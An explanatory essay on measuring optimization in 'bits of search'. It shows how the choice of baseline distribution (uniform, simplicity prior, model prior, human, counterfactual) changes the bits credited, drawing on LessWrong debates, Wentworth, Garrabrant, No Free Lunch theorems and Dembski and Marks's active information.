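# How the choice of reference distribution changes the number of bits credited to AI search

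## What a bit of search is and where the reference distribution enters

A bit of search measures how far a process has steered events towards good outcomes. An outcome is worth one bit if something at least as good would have happened half the time without the search, two bits if it would have happened a quarter of the time, and ten bits if it would have happened about once in a thousand tries. To count bits, someone therefore has to specify a probability distribution over what would have happened without the search, called the reference distribution or baseline. The same computer program can be worth thousands of bits against one baseline and one bit against another, and both calculations can be correct.

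Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the measure in *Optimization* (2008), partly because he thought arguments over whether a machine is "really intelligent" were beside the point. A system that can push the world into states it ranks highly can do great good or great harm, whatever we call it. People now also use the same unit to ask how much a person contributed when an AI system drafts several versions of a text or program and the person picks one. The maximum number of bits the person could have contributed is easy to calculate, but the total to compare it with depends on the reference distribution.

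### The definition

Yudkowsky gave the recipe again, with more of its subtleties, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It has four steps.

1. Fix a preference ordering, which is a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed. The ranking need not include any number for how much better one outcome is than the next.
2. Put a measure on the outcomes, meaning a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. Where the outcomes are finite in number, counting them will do.
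3. Take the outcome that the process reached and collect every outcome that ranks as high or higher. This set is the target region, T.
4. Divide the size of T by the size of the whole space. The result, P(T), is the probability that a random draw does at least as well. Take minus its base-2 logarithm.

In symbols:

bits of search = −log₂ P(T)

Yudkowsky called this quantity "optimization power". He took the logarithm because the raw improbabilities are unmanageable. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Twenty bits correspond to a target with a probability of about one in a million.

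*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a small example with eight equally likely outcomes. If a process reaches the second best, the target region holds two outcomes, the best and the second best, so P(T) is 2/8 and the process is credited with 2 bits. Reaching the best would be credited with 3 bits, the fourth best with 1 bit, and the worst with none, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

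A random draw from these eight outcomes scores about 1.09 bits on average, because it sometimes lands near the top. A single result worth a bit or two is therefore weak evidence that any search took place. For this reason, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by its expected number of bits over the outcomes it might lead to.

The ordering of outcomes has to come from somewhere other than the result. If someone flips a coin thirty times and then declares that the exact sequence was the goal, the coin appears to have done 30 bits of search. Yudkowsky's answer was that a claim about a process's goal, and how strongly the process can pursue it, is justified only if it shortens the description of future observations. The bit count also leaves out the resources used, so *Optimization* treats intelligence as a separate quantity, optimization power divided by the resources spent.

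### Where the baseline comes in

The baseline enters at step 2. Counting outcomes amounts to choosing the uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability, and that choice is seldom the only reasonable one. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* uses a Toyota Corolla to show how the number of bits depends on the comparison class. Among all arrangements of the Corolla's roughly 10²⁹ atoms, cars are almost infinitely rare. Among running vehicles made of the same atoms, cars as good as the Corolla are still rare, but much less so. Rearranging only the parts of its air conditioner gives thousands of configurations, and a search among them can yield at most about 13 bits.

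A wiki entry of the time described a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take "a million random tries" to match. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objected that the phrase had no exact meaning. The objection is fair, because the tries must come from some distribution and the phrase does not name it. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* had offered two candidates, a random selection from the space of outcomes and a prior measure of how probable outcomes are when no optimizer is around. The two can assign very different probabilities to the same outcome. For example, a ball at the bottom of a valley occupies a rare position among all the positions on the hillside, so random selection makes it improbable, but the prior measure makes it likely because the ball would end up there without an optimizer.

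*Towards Measures of Optimisation* settles the formal question by replacing the count with a default distribution, which represents one's beliefs about the outcome if one does nothing or takes some default action. How to choose that default is a separate dispute. The eight outcomes then need not be equally likely. If the two best outcomes have a combined probability of 1/32 under the default distribution, the process that reached the second best gets credit for 5 bits instead of 2. If their combined probability is 1/2, it gets credit for 1 bit.

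Surprisal, which often comes up alongside bits of search, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of one particular outcome. It is easy to calculate for text with a language model, which gives each token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. The surprisal of the whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The target region always contains the outcome itself and usually many others, so bits of search never exceed surprisal. The two are equal only when no other outcome with nonzero probability is at least as good.

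KL divergence compares two whole distributions. Draw outcomes x from a distribution R, and average the logarithm of how much more probable R makes them than the baseline P does:

D(R‖P) = average over x from R of log₂ [R(x) / P(x)]

If a search process R always lands in the target region T, its KL divergence from the baseline P, D(R‖P), is at least −log₂ P(T). It equals that number when R is the baseline restricted to T. Bits of search are therefore the smallest divergence from the baseline that guarantees a result at least this good. A process that always produces the same string in T has a divergence equal to that string's surprisal, which is larger than −log₂ P(T) if the baseline gives any probability to other strings in T.

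### The rule for changing baseline

Let P and Q be two baselines for the same result. Since each figure is minus a logarithm, the difference between them is a ratio of probabilities:

(bits under P) − (bits under Q) = log₂ [Q(T) / P(T)]

The number of bits credited to the search falls by one each time a new reference distribution doubles the probability of the target region T. Two reference distributions that assign T the same total probability give the same number of bits, even if they assign very different probabilities to bad outcomes or spread probability differently within T.

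The correction depends on T, so it changes from one task to the next, and a change of reference distribution can reorder results from different tasks. Suppose a result on one task earns 10 bits under P and 2 under Q, while a result on another earns 5 under P and 6 under Q. The first result has more bits than the second under P but fewer under Q. Within a single task, changing the distribution may turn a difference into a tie but cannot reverse the order, because the target region of a better outcome always sits inside that of a worse one, and a subset never has more probability than the set that contains it.

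If baseline Q gives every outcome at least one-thousandth of the probability that baseline P gives it, then the bits under Q can exceed the bits under P by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, on any task. The bits under Q can still be far fewer than under P.

### Four candidates

Most discussion of search by AI systems draws on four baselines.

The uniform distribution gives every string of a given length the same probability. Blind search, which draws candidates at random and uses no feedback, usually samples from this distribution. Plain counting also uses it as the baseline.

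A simplicity prior gives more probability to the outputs of shorter programs. A long string that a short program can print therefore takes few bits of search to find, even though the uniform distribution gives it the same probability as a random string of the same length.

The model prior is the distribution of a language model's samples before any selection. It is defined for a stated prompt and sampling setting, so changing the prompt changes the baseline.

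The human baseline is the distribution of what people of a stated skill would produce in the same situation. Yudkowsky noticed in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people are drawn to this baseline. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, because they reach it without apparent effort, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it.

### When an AI proposes and a person picks

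A person who chooses one of k options supplies at most log₂ k bits, because a message naming the chosen option never needs to be longer than that on average. Choosing among eight options, for example, supplies at most 3 bits. A predictable choice supplies less, and someone who always takes the first option supplies nothing. The same limit applies to probabilities. If the k options are independent samples from a model, the chance that at least one falls in the target region is at most k times the chance for a single sample, so even a perfect judge can multiply the chance of success by at most k. A lucky batch may score higher, but the limit applies only to what the choosing adds.

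In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the writer Gwern estimates how many bits he contributed to an illustration he made with the image generator Midjourney. He went through five to ten rounds, each time picking the best of four images, which he counts as under 2 bits a round and under 20 bits in all. He counts under 20 more for his text prompt, and style settings and some editing bring his total to below 65 bits. By comparison, he credits fewer than 10 bits to a blogger who takes the first image from a prompt of one to three words. He calls all the numbers upper bounds, but they are rough. For example, he counts under 9 bits for a choice among up to 1,000 styles, though the base-2 logarithm is nearer 10. On this count, picking makes up about a third of the total, which includes only Gwern's own inputs. The exact image file might be a megabyte, or eight million bits, and 20 bits is a negligible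 share of that. Gwern thinks that comparison is worthless, since most of the file's bits encode details that matter to nobody.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, formally measure a share of this kind. They take the surprisal of a text under a language model without the user's input, subtract its surprisal with the input, and divide the difference by the first figure. In two samples of real conversations with ChatGPT, a request to edit or rewrite scored 92.86% human and a request for help with creative writing scored 16.14%. The denominator is a model's surprisal, so a different model gives a different percentage. ChatGPT does not release its probabilities, so Xie and colleagues used an openly available model, Llama-3, for these samples. They found that such substitutions preserved the expected order, with more human input scoring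 higher. Human annotators also agreed with the measure on which of two texts owed more to a person in 95.93% of pairs, though the test included only pairs that the measure had placed more than 0.1 apart. These results are good evidence for the ranking but provide little support for the percentages. The measure also credits only what the user typed, so someone who typed one line and then chose carefully among eight drafts would get no credit for the choosing.

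A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of reference distribution can change the bit count. Suppose a coding system writes a function 200 tokens long, using a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and a person picks it out of eight options. Under the uniform distribution, each token has a surprisal of log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, and the whole function has about 3,322 bits. That is an upper limit on the bits of search, because the target region also includes other 200-token strings that work equally well, such as the same function with a variable renamed. Now suppose that one in 8,192 of the model's samples is as good as this function, and that half of all competent programmers would do as well. The count is then 13 bits relative to the model's samples and 1 bit relative to competent programmers.

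| Baseline | Chance of a result at least as good | Total bits | The pick (at most 3 bits) against the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | at least 1 in 2³³²² | at most 3,322 | about 0.1% |
| Model prior | 1 in 8,192 | 13 | 23% |
| Human baseline | 1 in 2 | 1 | 300% |

The rule for changing baselines explains the gaps. Moving from uniform strings to the model's samples removes up to 3,309 bits, which is the model's advantage, before any selection, over typing tokens at random. Moving from the model to competent programmers removes another 12 bits, because in this example the programmers succeed 4,096 times as often as a single sample does.

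The 300% figure is not a valid share because it compares numbers with different baselines. The 3-bit limit depends on the model's probabilities, since the eight options came from the model, while the 1-bit total depends on what programmers would write. The uniform row mixes baselines in the same way, but its large total makes the problem less obvious. In the model-prior row, both numbers use the same distribution, so the comparison is useful. A person choosing among eight samples would find a function this good in the batch only about once in 1,024 attempts. If the system delivers one nearly every time, roughly 10 bits come from something other than the person's choice, perhaps from drafts the system discarded before the person saw any, or from running the code and trying again.

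## Arguments about what the default distribution should be

The definition of a bit does not specify a baseline, so anyone who counts bits has to argue for one. Most of that argument took place between 2008 and 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The literature is informal, and some of its best points come from commenters.

### Counting outcomes is not neutral

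Under a uniform distribution, the number of bits credited to an agent depends on how many outcomes are counted as possible, even though this baseline seems to assume the least. *How to measure optimisation power* illustrates this with an example, and its author, Stuart Armstrong, credits the point to a reader, Tim Tyler. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible printouts and none of the others is as good as 0, so the agent is credited with about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it is credited with about 66 bits for printing the same 0, because there are more worse numbers it could have printed, although the task is no harder.

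One commenter used arithmetic to show that widening the range of possible outcomes raises the bit count. Finding the smallest prime above a million is worth about 30 bits if the answer may run up to a billion, and about 40 bits if it may run up to a trillion. Adding absurd options also raises the count. Another commenter, writing under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics hold in one entry and break in a different way in each of the others. If the list includes a million such broken worlds, all ranked below the real one, a stone lying in a field is credited with about 20 bits.

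When outcomes vary continuously, there is no obvious way to count them. Suppose a machine cuts squares of cloth with sides of up to one metre, and smaller squares are better. If it cuts a square with a side of 12.5 centimetres, the chance of doing at least as well is 1/8 under a uniform distribution over side length, which gives 3 bits, but 1/64 under a uniform distribution over area, which gives 6 bits.

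These cases count against the uniform baseline more than against measuring in bits. Suppose the default for the printer first picks a length, with every length equally likely, and then picks uniformly among the numbers of that length. The chance of 0 is then 1 in 100 on the ten-digit printer and 1 in 200 on the twenty-digit one, so the bigger printer adds one bit instead of 33. This default resembles a crude simplicity prior. It still needs to be justified, because "all lengths are equally likely" is no more obviously true of printers than "all numbers are equally likely".

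### What a human judge takes for granted

People judging by instinct seldom make the mistake of using a uniform distribution. They use a human baseline instead, and Yudkowsky explains why in his eighth remark on the definition in *Measuring Optimization Power*. A person assessing a problem assumes a base level of intelligence, their own, and so assigns most of the probability to obvious solutions.

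Yudkowsky used the choice of baseline to explain why people in 2008 could say that artificial intelligence had made no progress at all. Suppose a judge's baseline gives the obvious solution a probability of 90%. A program that finds it earns about 0.15 bits, and a program that misses it and does worse than everything the judge had in mind earns nothing. Both programs might earn thousands of bits against random noise, but against the judge's baseline they look, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "dumber than a village idiot".

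He also thought that human impressiveness was a poor basis for a measure, because it follows more rules than a single baseline can express. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People consider all its games together no more impressive than writing the program, even though the program has to search afresh in every game.

Part of this difference comes from the choice of baseline. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. If one win against a given opponent were worth 50 bits compared with random legal moves, a hundred independent wins would be worth 5,000. Suppose the baseline instead includes some chance, for example 1 in 2²⁰⁰, that somebody writes a program that wins every game. Winning every game then has at least that probability, so the wins can't be worth more than 200 bits, however many games are played. A judge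 who gives credit only for the program is using something like the second baseline.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay worried that a climber who walks up the only hill in a region seems to do less than one who finds the highest peak among hundreds, yet both earn the same number of bits if the regions are the same size and the summits equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was asking about effort, which depends on who is searching. A search that looks hard to one mind may be as simple as water running downhill to another. He added that, since a program could by then play provably perfect checkers, the argument seemed to imply that playing checkers required no optimization power. Another reader objected that knowing a solution does not mean that it took no optimization to produce. By the formula, the objection is correct, because a perfect checkers program still beats random moves by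 many bits. It earns none only against a baseline that already contains the solution.

### What would have happened anyway

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers another candidate besides noise and a human being. Its default is what one expects to happen without the system. Yudkowsky's second remark treats the bits as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be under that default.

One participant in that discussion imagines building a robot that tidies rooms, where a room can end up either tidy or untidy. The builder is almost certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, and gives a tidy room a probability of 1 in 2,048. If the robot tidies the room, it earns 11 bits. Those bits come from the builder's confidence about the room, not from uncertainty about the robot. A builder who was even surer that the room would stay untidy without the robot would give it more bits.

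The counterfactual reading handles the list of broken laws of physics. Physics would have held without the stone, so the stone gets no credit. This reading also suits most practical questions about credit, because people who ask what a system contributed usually want to know what would be missing without it.

Armstrong had already found a difficulty with this idea. The system in the earlier example earns 2 bits by reaching the second best of eight outcomes that would be equally likely if the system did not exist. But a complete description of an outcome includes whether the system existed, so the world that came about, which contains the system, is not one of those eight. To award the 2 bits, somebody has to declare that this world is the same as the second best of the eight "apart from" the system, which may have changed a great deal along the way. Armstrong concluded that the measure needs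 some coarse-graining, meaning a rule that groups detailed worlds into broader outcomes.

The rule is easy to apply to the room because only tidiness affects the ranking, so a tidy room with a robot in it ranks equal to a tidy room without one. The problem returns when the ranking depends on the system itself. Suppose a program's ranking places every world in which it is running above every world in which it is not. The default contains no world with the program in it, so the target region has probability zero, and the program is credited with infinitely many bits as soon as someone switches it on. An evaluator can avoid this by ranking only the output, such as the function or the chess move.

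### The observer who knows everything

Probabilities describe someone's knowledge, and several people in the 2023 discussion objected to making optimization depend on what someone knows. One of them, Garrett Baker, argued that learning how an agent works would make its behaviour less surprising and so, by this measure, less optimized. In the limit, "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer".

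Baker's opponent replied that the measure is how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer, which an observer who knows there is one can still work out. Baker objected that this was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which might work as a test but does not explain what atoms are. His opponent answered that bits measure optimization as length measures objects, and nobody defines an object as a thing with length.

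Another participant then restated Baker's worry in a stronger form, arguing that the world goes only one way. Someone with complete information would see that the robot cleans the room and would have no alternative left to compare with. The participant who had given the robot example replied that the comparison is with a fixed baseline. More information about the actual world can move our estimate of it closer to that baseline or further away, so the number of bits need not shrink to zero. Anyone uneasy about imaginary worlds could run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room once with the robot and once without.

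This reply answers the claim that the bits vanish, but complete knowledge causes a different problem. An observer who knew everything about the empty room would know whether it would stay untidy. If it would, a tidy room has probability zero without the robot, and the robot is credited with infinitely many bits; otherwise it is credited with none. The robot is credited with 11 bits only because the builder is not quite certain whether the empty room would stay untidy.

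A controlled experiment replaces the builder's uncertainty with a frequency that other people can check. It needs many rooms, because one room that stays untidy without the robot isn't enough to estimate how often such rooms become tidy. If 100 rooms without the robot all stay untidy, the usual statistical bound puts the chance of a tidy one below about 3%, which shows that the robot contributes at least 5 bits. Showing that it contributes 11 would take thousands of rooms. Someone also has to decide which rooms count as the same.

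Yudkowsky wrote in his original essay that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on the essay compared this to the misuse of p-values in statistics. If any optimizer nearby would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though only 1 outcome in 1,024 would be that good by chance. The bits give only the probability of doing this well without the system, so deciding whether a system was responsible also requires the probability of the outcome with it.

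### Forgetting the agent

In 2023, Abram Demski used an example from Yudkowsky to show that the baseline cannot simply be what the observer believes. Yudkowsky is in an unfamiliar city, and a local friend is driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive, but not any single turn. Trips drawn at random from his beliefs would take many different routes, but nearly all would end at the airport, because he believes that his friend knows the way. If he gives arrival a probability of 95%, the friend is credited with 0.07 bits. The friend gets proper credit only against an invented baseline in which the car turns at random at every intersection. With 20 intersections, three choices at each and a single good route, that baseline gives about 32 bits.

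Building the invented baseline means forgetting that the friend is an agent while remembering everything else, including the streets and the car. People can often do this, but Demski doubted that anyone could write down a general procedure for it. He suspected that the procedure would have to contain an agency detector, since one must identify the agent before removing it. The bit count would then be useful for checking agents that someone had already located, but not for finding them.

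One reader answered that the deletion did not seem so strange. When admiring a competent friend, this reader naturally imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation and compares the two. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted whether any satisfying mathematical version exists that does not rely on an agent detector somewhere.

Demski's objection matters a great deal for a theory of what agents are, but less for measuring a piece of software, which often already has a boundary between the search and the rest of the system. If a coding system writes eight drafts and keeps the best, an engineer can turn off the selection step and leave the model running, and the first draft then serves as the default. The default is less clear if the model is removed too, because the programmer might have written the function by hand, used another company's model or given up, and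 the software doesn't determine which.

Demski proposed an alternative, called endorsement, that lets observers keep their honest beliefs. Alice regards Bob as pursuing a goal if, supposing she had that goal herself, she would adopt his choice on learning it. This gives a yes or no instead of a number. Demski hoped to recover degrees by asking whether Alice would still follow Carol after learning what Bob chose, but a reader found a counterexample in which this ranking is not transitive. Y guesses a hidden coin flip and is wrong a quarter of the time, Z guesses it and is wrong one time in a hundred, and X signals only whether Z was wrong. Alice follows Y over X and Z over Y, but she does not always follow Z over X, because when X signals that Z was wrong, she does the opposite of what Z did.

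Another reader objected that children are clearly agents, even though an adult would copy few of their choices. Demski answered that the child should be judged from a point of view with less information or computing power than the adult's, which is again a choice of baseline. The adult gives the child little credit for the same reason that Yudkowsky's human judge gives little credit to an obvious solution.

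### Is the default the entire problem?

The most sweeping objection in the 2023 thread is that "figuring out the 'default' distribution is the entire problem, basically". Its author accepts that a good default would give sensible numbers, for example by making tacos less likely in a desert than in Berkeley, where they are easy to get. But working out how much less likely requires knowing what makes some goals harder than others, which is what the measure was supposed to reveal.

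The same commenter offers a second puzzle, in which one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. If optimization power is measured against all possible worlds, whoever presses the first button shows vastly more of it, although the two buttons are equally easy to press.

Using a random choice among the agent's available options as the default solves the button puzzle, because pressing the better of two buttons is then worth 1 bit, however good the result. One participant in an older thread noted that this default also does not count a paralysed person as less intelligent for being unable to raise an arm, since raising it is not among their options. The same participant objected that the score then depends on where the injury is. If the paralysis comes from damage to the brain instead of the nerves or muscles, raising the arm does count as an option.

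One participant hoped to avoid choosing a default distribution by replacing probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state. The argument was that an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of water, whatever anyone believes about it, but the mathematics was unfinished. Another participant argued that a counterfactual prior is unavoidable, and that people who claim to have dispensed with it end up with a formula equivalent to some particular prior "while pretending it is 'objective'". The examples of the printer and the squares of cloth support this view.

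A more modest suggestion, made under Armstrong's post, is to describe a powerful system through a series of simpler systems leading up to it, measuring each against the outputs of the one before, instead of looking for one correct default. For example, suppose a basic system A reaches a target region one time in 128, an improved system B reaches it one time in 8, and a third system C reaches it every time. C's success is worth 3 bits against B and 7 against A, and the 4-bit difference is B's advantage over A on this target. The figures add up only because all three refer to the same target region, so improvements measured on different tasks can't be added this way.

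### Bits over a distance

Searches usually matter because of their effects downstream of the system's own output, so the default distribution has to cover those effects too. In 2022 John Wentworth, another researcher on agency, proved that bits of optimization, measured as a KL divergence from the default, can be lost but not gained further downstream. If a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots by default, and tipping the box makes it equally likely to land in any of 4 of them, the divergence is 2 bits.

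Let M₀ be the optimizer's direct output, M₁ the part of the world it affects first, M₂ the part that M₁ affects, and so on. Let D(Mᵢ) be the divergence between layer i's actual distribution and its distribution under the reference. The actual and reference cases differ only in the optimizer, so each layer responds to the previous one in the same way in both. The proof computes the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers in two ways.

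1. It equals D(Mᵢ) plus the average divergence of Mᵢ₊₁ once Mᵢ is known. The second term is zero, because Mᵢ₊₁ responds to Mᵢ in the same way in both cases.
2. It also equals D(Mᵢ₊₁) plus the average divergence of Mᵢ once Mᵢ₊₁ is known. A divergence is never negative, so the total is at least D(Mᵢ₊₁).

Therefore D(Mᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Mᵢ). A reader pointed out that a standard textbook already presents this inequality as a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

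Another reader illustrated the theorem with an online game that accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs a second, or 36 million an hour. Any outcome a player can reliably cause in an hour, such as every character in the game falling over dead, must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000.

That figure requires every sequence of inputs to be equally likely in the reference. A third reader objected that when the player walks away from a game, the inputs stay at zero. If the reference is all zeros, any key press has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. With the uniform reference the limit is finite, but the reader thought it trivial, because every sequence the player could choose was assumed to be equally likely. The marble example also assumes that the slots are equally likely.

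The theorem still holds despite the objection, since its proof works for any reference, and Wentworth had listed several, including the outputs of a randomly initialized neural network. But the objection undermines the interpretation of the limit as a fact about the player. Suppose the reference presses each key independently 1% of the time. A press then counts for 6.6 bits and a pause for about 0.015, so an hour with a million presses has a limit of about 7 million bits instead of 36 million, and an hour with more presses has a higher limit. The best suggestion in the thread was to use an instinctive player with no goal as the reference, but nobody knew how to construct one, and modelling a person's habitual choices is hard.

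The uniform reference can also give strangely low bit counts to small actions with large effects. One reader imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. If the code is 200 characters long at 8 bits each, the sender has applied at most 1,600 bits. A reply accepted this and added that the sender could not choose the superintelligence's goal without supplying more bits. The accounting is consistent, but 1,600 bits is a very poor measure of how much the act changed the world.

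### Formulas that try to reduce the dependence

Choosing a default is awkward, and a better formula might reduce the need for one. Wentworth had earlier shown how to derive a distribution from the preferences themselves, by making an outcome twice as probable for each extra unit of utility, the number that expresses how much an agent values it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that, if bits are counted this way, the extra bits of one action over another equal its extra expected utility. Doubling every utility therefore doubles the extra bits, and since the scale of utility is arbitrary, the number of bits is too.

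Ranking outcomes without utilities does not avoid the problem of choosing a distribution either. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) discusses how to combine the rankings of many successive states, using Alex Altair's absolute optimization, the number of bits needed to describe how far up the ranking a state is. In general, that measure also uses a probability distribution.

In August 2023 a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took a more systematic approach and listed what a good measure should do. The score should:

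- vary continuously with the probabilities and utilities;
- stay the same if someone multiplies all utilities by a positive number;
- stay the same if someone adds a constant to all utilities;
- be zero if expected utility is the same as under the default;
- rise whenever expected utility rises;
- equal the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A seventh, informal condition was that the measure be interesting and not weird. Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six formal conditions. It can give more bits to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and gets 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but gets 0.79 bits on average.

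The main result is that any measure meeting all six formal conditions is expected utility on a new scale, with zero set at what the default would have achieved. If the scale stays fixed, changing the default moves every action's score by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same. But the score is no longer a count of bits, and it adds no information beyond expected utility. The sequel calls this only moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure, because a scale that depended on the default in some subtle way might still be useful.

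One commenter questioned the conditions themselves. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from a successful armed robbery, and the commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is harder to do. The reply was that one may want to credit only useful optimization. The two sides want to measure different things, so no formula will satisfy both.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agency, proposed giving up the condition about averages. His measure starts from the disturbance an action causes, whatever its goal, and gives credit only for the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. Anything beyond that is wasted motion. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, p as the default and a as the distribution the action produces, the score for an improvement is:

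score = the smallest D(p‖r) over all distributions r whose expected utility is at least that of a

When an action makes things worse, the formula subtracts the least disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the default. The measure meets the other five formal conditions.

The score still requires a default distribution, p, and the tidying robot example shows how much the choice of p matters. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time. Because there are only two outcomes, success and failure, the distribution closest to p that does as well as the robot is the robot's own, so the score is easy to calculate.

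| Chance of a tidy room without the robot | Average bits of search | Garrabrant's score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2,048 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 19.8 | 6.6 |

Lowering the default chance of a tidy room from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,048 nearly triples Garrabrant's score. Lowering it further hardly changes the score, while the bits of search keep climbing. The score levels off because D(p‖r) weights each outcome by its probability under the default, which almost always produces a mess. The robot leaves a mess 1% of the time, so the score settles near log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. In this range the score depends on how seldom the robot fails, not on how rare tidy rooms are by default. A robot that never failed would score infinity. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives that robot 11 bits when the default chance is 1 in 2,048, exactly its bits of search, and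 makes the score depend fully on the default again.

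## Uniform and simplicity-weighted baselines in the theory of search

Most of the defaults in that debate depend on somebody's expectations about a room, a driver or a game. Mathematicians and computer scientists had already studied baselines meant to favour nobody. A uniform baseline gives every candidate, or every problem, the same weight, while a simplicity-weighted baseline gives more weight to whatever a short program can produce. Both still involve a choice that somebody has to justify.

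### When every problem counts equally

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared search methods across all possible problems. A problem here is a table that gives every candidate a score. A method tries candidates one at a time and chooses each on the basis of the scores it has seen so far. Let a be the method, m the number of different candidates it has tried, and d the list of scores it has seen. Their theorem is that the sum

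Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all possible tables f,

is the same for every method a. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for all methods. On average, a hill climber, which always moves to the best neighbouring candidate, finds high scores no faster than a hill descender or blind search.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are each either good or bad, which makes eight possible tables. One method tries A and then B. Another tries A, then B if A was good or C if A was bad. Both methods find a good candidate within two tries on six of the eight tables.

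Olle Häggström's *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007) gives a short proof of the "no free lunch" (NFL) theorem. Picking a table at random, with all tables equally likely, is the same as filling in each score separately by rolling a fair die with one face per possible score. The next score is then a fresh roll, whichever candidate the method goes to and whatever it has seen before. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck lying face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

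The theorem requires a finite number of candidates and scores, which is true on any digital computer. The method may learn about the problem only by trying candidates, which excludes methods such as branch and bound that reason from the cost of partial solutions. Comparisons between methods ignore running time and repeated tries of the same candidate. The most demanding condition is that all tables get equal weight. Häggström's proof also works under a weaker condition, that shuffling the scores among the candidates leaves their joint probabilities unchanged, as it does with the cards.

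Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems a practitioner faces certainly do not have a flat distribution, and that they chose one for reasons more theoretical than practical. But they warned that a practitioner who builds no knowledge of the problem into a method has no formal assurance that it will work.

Blind search can still do well at modest goals. In a passage from 1999, reprinted in The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), Thomas English pointed out that 916 random tries will, with 99.99% certainty, find a candidate better than 99% of the others, however many candidates there are. A result in the top 1% counts as about 6.6 bits. Reaching 20 bits with the same certainty takes nearly ten million tries, and each further bit doubles the number of tries.

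### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, built a system of accounts on this idea. William Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things need an intelligent cause, and Robert Marks is an engineer. They write p for the probability that blind search succeeds and q for the probability that the method under study succeeds, and define

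active information = log₂(q / p)

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000, or 13.6 bits. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to try, so eight guesses succeed with probability 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. The active information from the tip is the difference, 5 bits. A false tip can lower the probability of success from p to a smaller q, which makes the active information negative.

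Active information is the rule for changing baselines, applied to a change from blind search to the method's own distribution. A method that always succeeds has a success probability q of 1, so its active information equals the number of bits credited to the result under blind search.

### The 133-bit phrase

The best-known example comes from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*, in which a program evolves a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, each either a space or one of 26 letters, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. One uniform draw hits the line with probability 27⁻²⁸, which corresponds to 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits.

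Cumulative selection finds the line quickly because it keeps partial successes. In Dembski and Marks's version, the searcher learns after each try which characters are right, keeps those and redraws the rest. The chance of having the whole line after Q tries is

q = [1 − (26/27)^Q]²⁸

and it reaches 52% at 100 tries. A hundred blind draws of the whole line would succeed about once in 10³⁸ attempts, so the active information is about 126 bits.

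Changing the baseline for each draw matters much less. Dembski and Marks note that using the ordinary frequencies of English letters reduces the average from 4.76 to 4.05 bits per character, or by about 20 bits over 28 characters.

| What produces the string | Bits for a 28-character line |
|---|---|
| One uniform draw | 133 |
| 100 uniform draws | 126.5 |
| One draw with English letter frequencies | about 113 for typical text |
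| 100 tries, keeping the correct letters | 0.9 |

Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, complain that Dembski had earlier described Dawkins's program in three steps, two of which appear nowhere in Dawkins's text. But such a search can be fast without locking correct letters in place. Dembski and Marks also analyse a search for a binary string, which flips one random digit at a time and keeps the change only if it brings the string closer to the target. For 131 digits, the length they simulated, this search needs about 715 flips on average even if every digit starts out wrong, while blind search would need more than 10³⁹ draws.

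The speed of the search depends on how much the judge reveals. If the judge confirmed only complete blocks of seven characters, each block of the Hamlet line would take about ten billion tries on average. If the judge confirmed only the entire line, the search would be blind.

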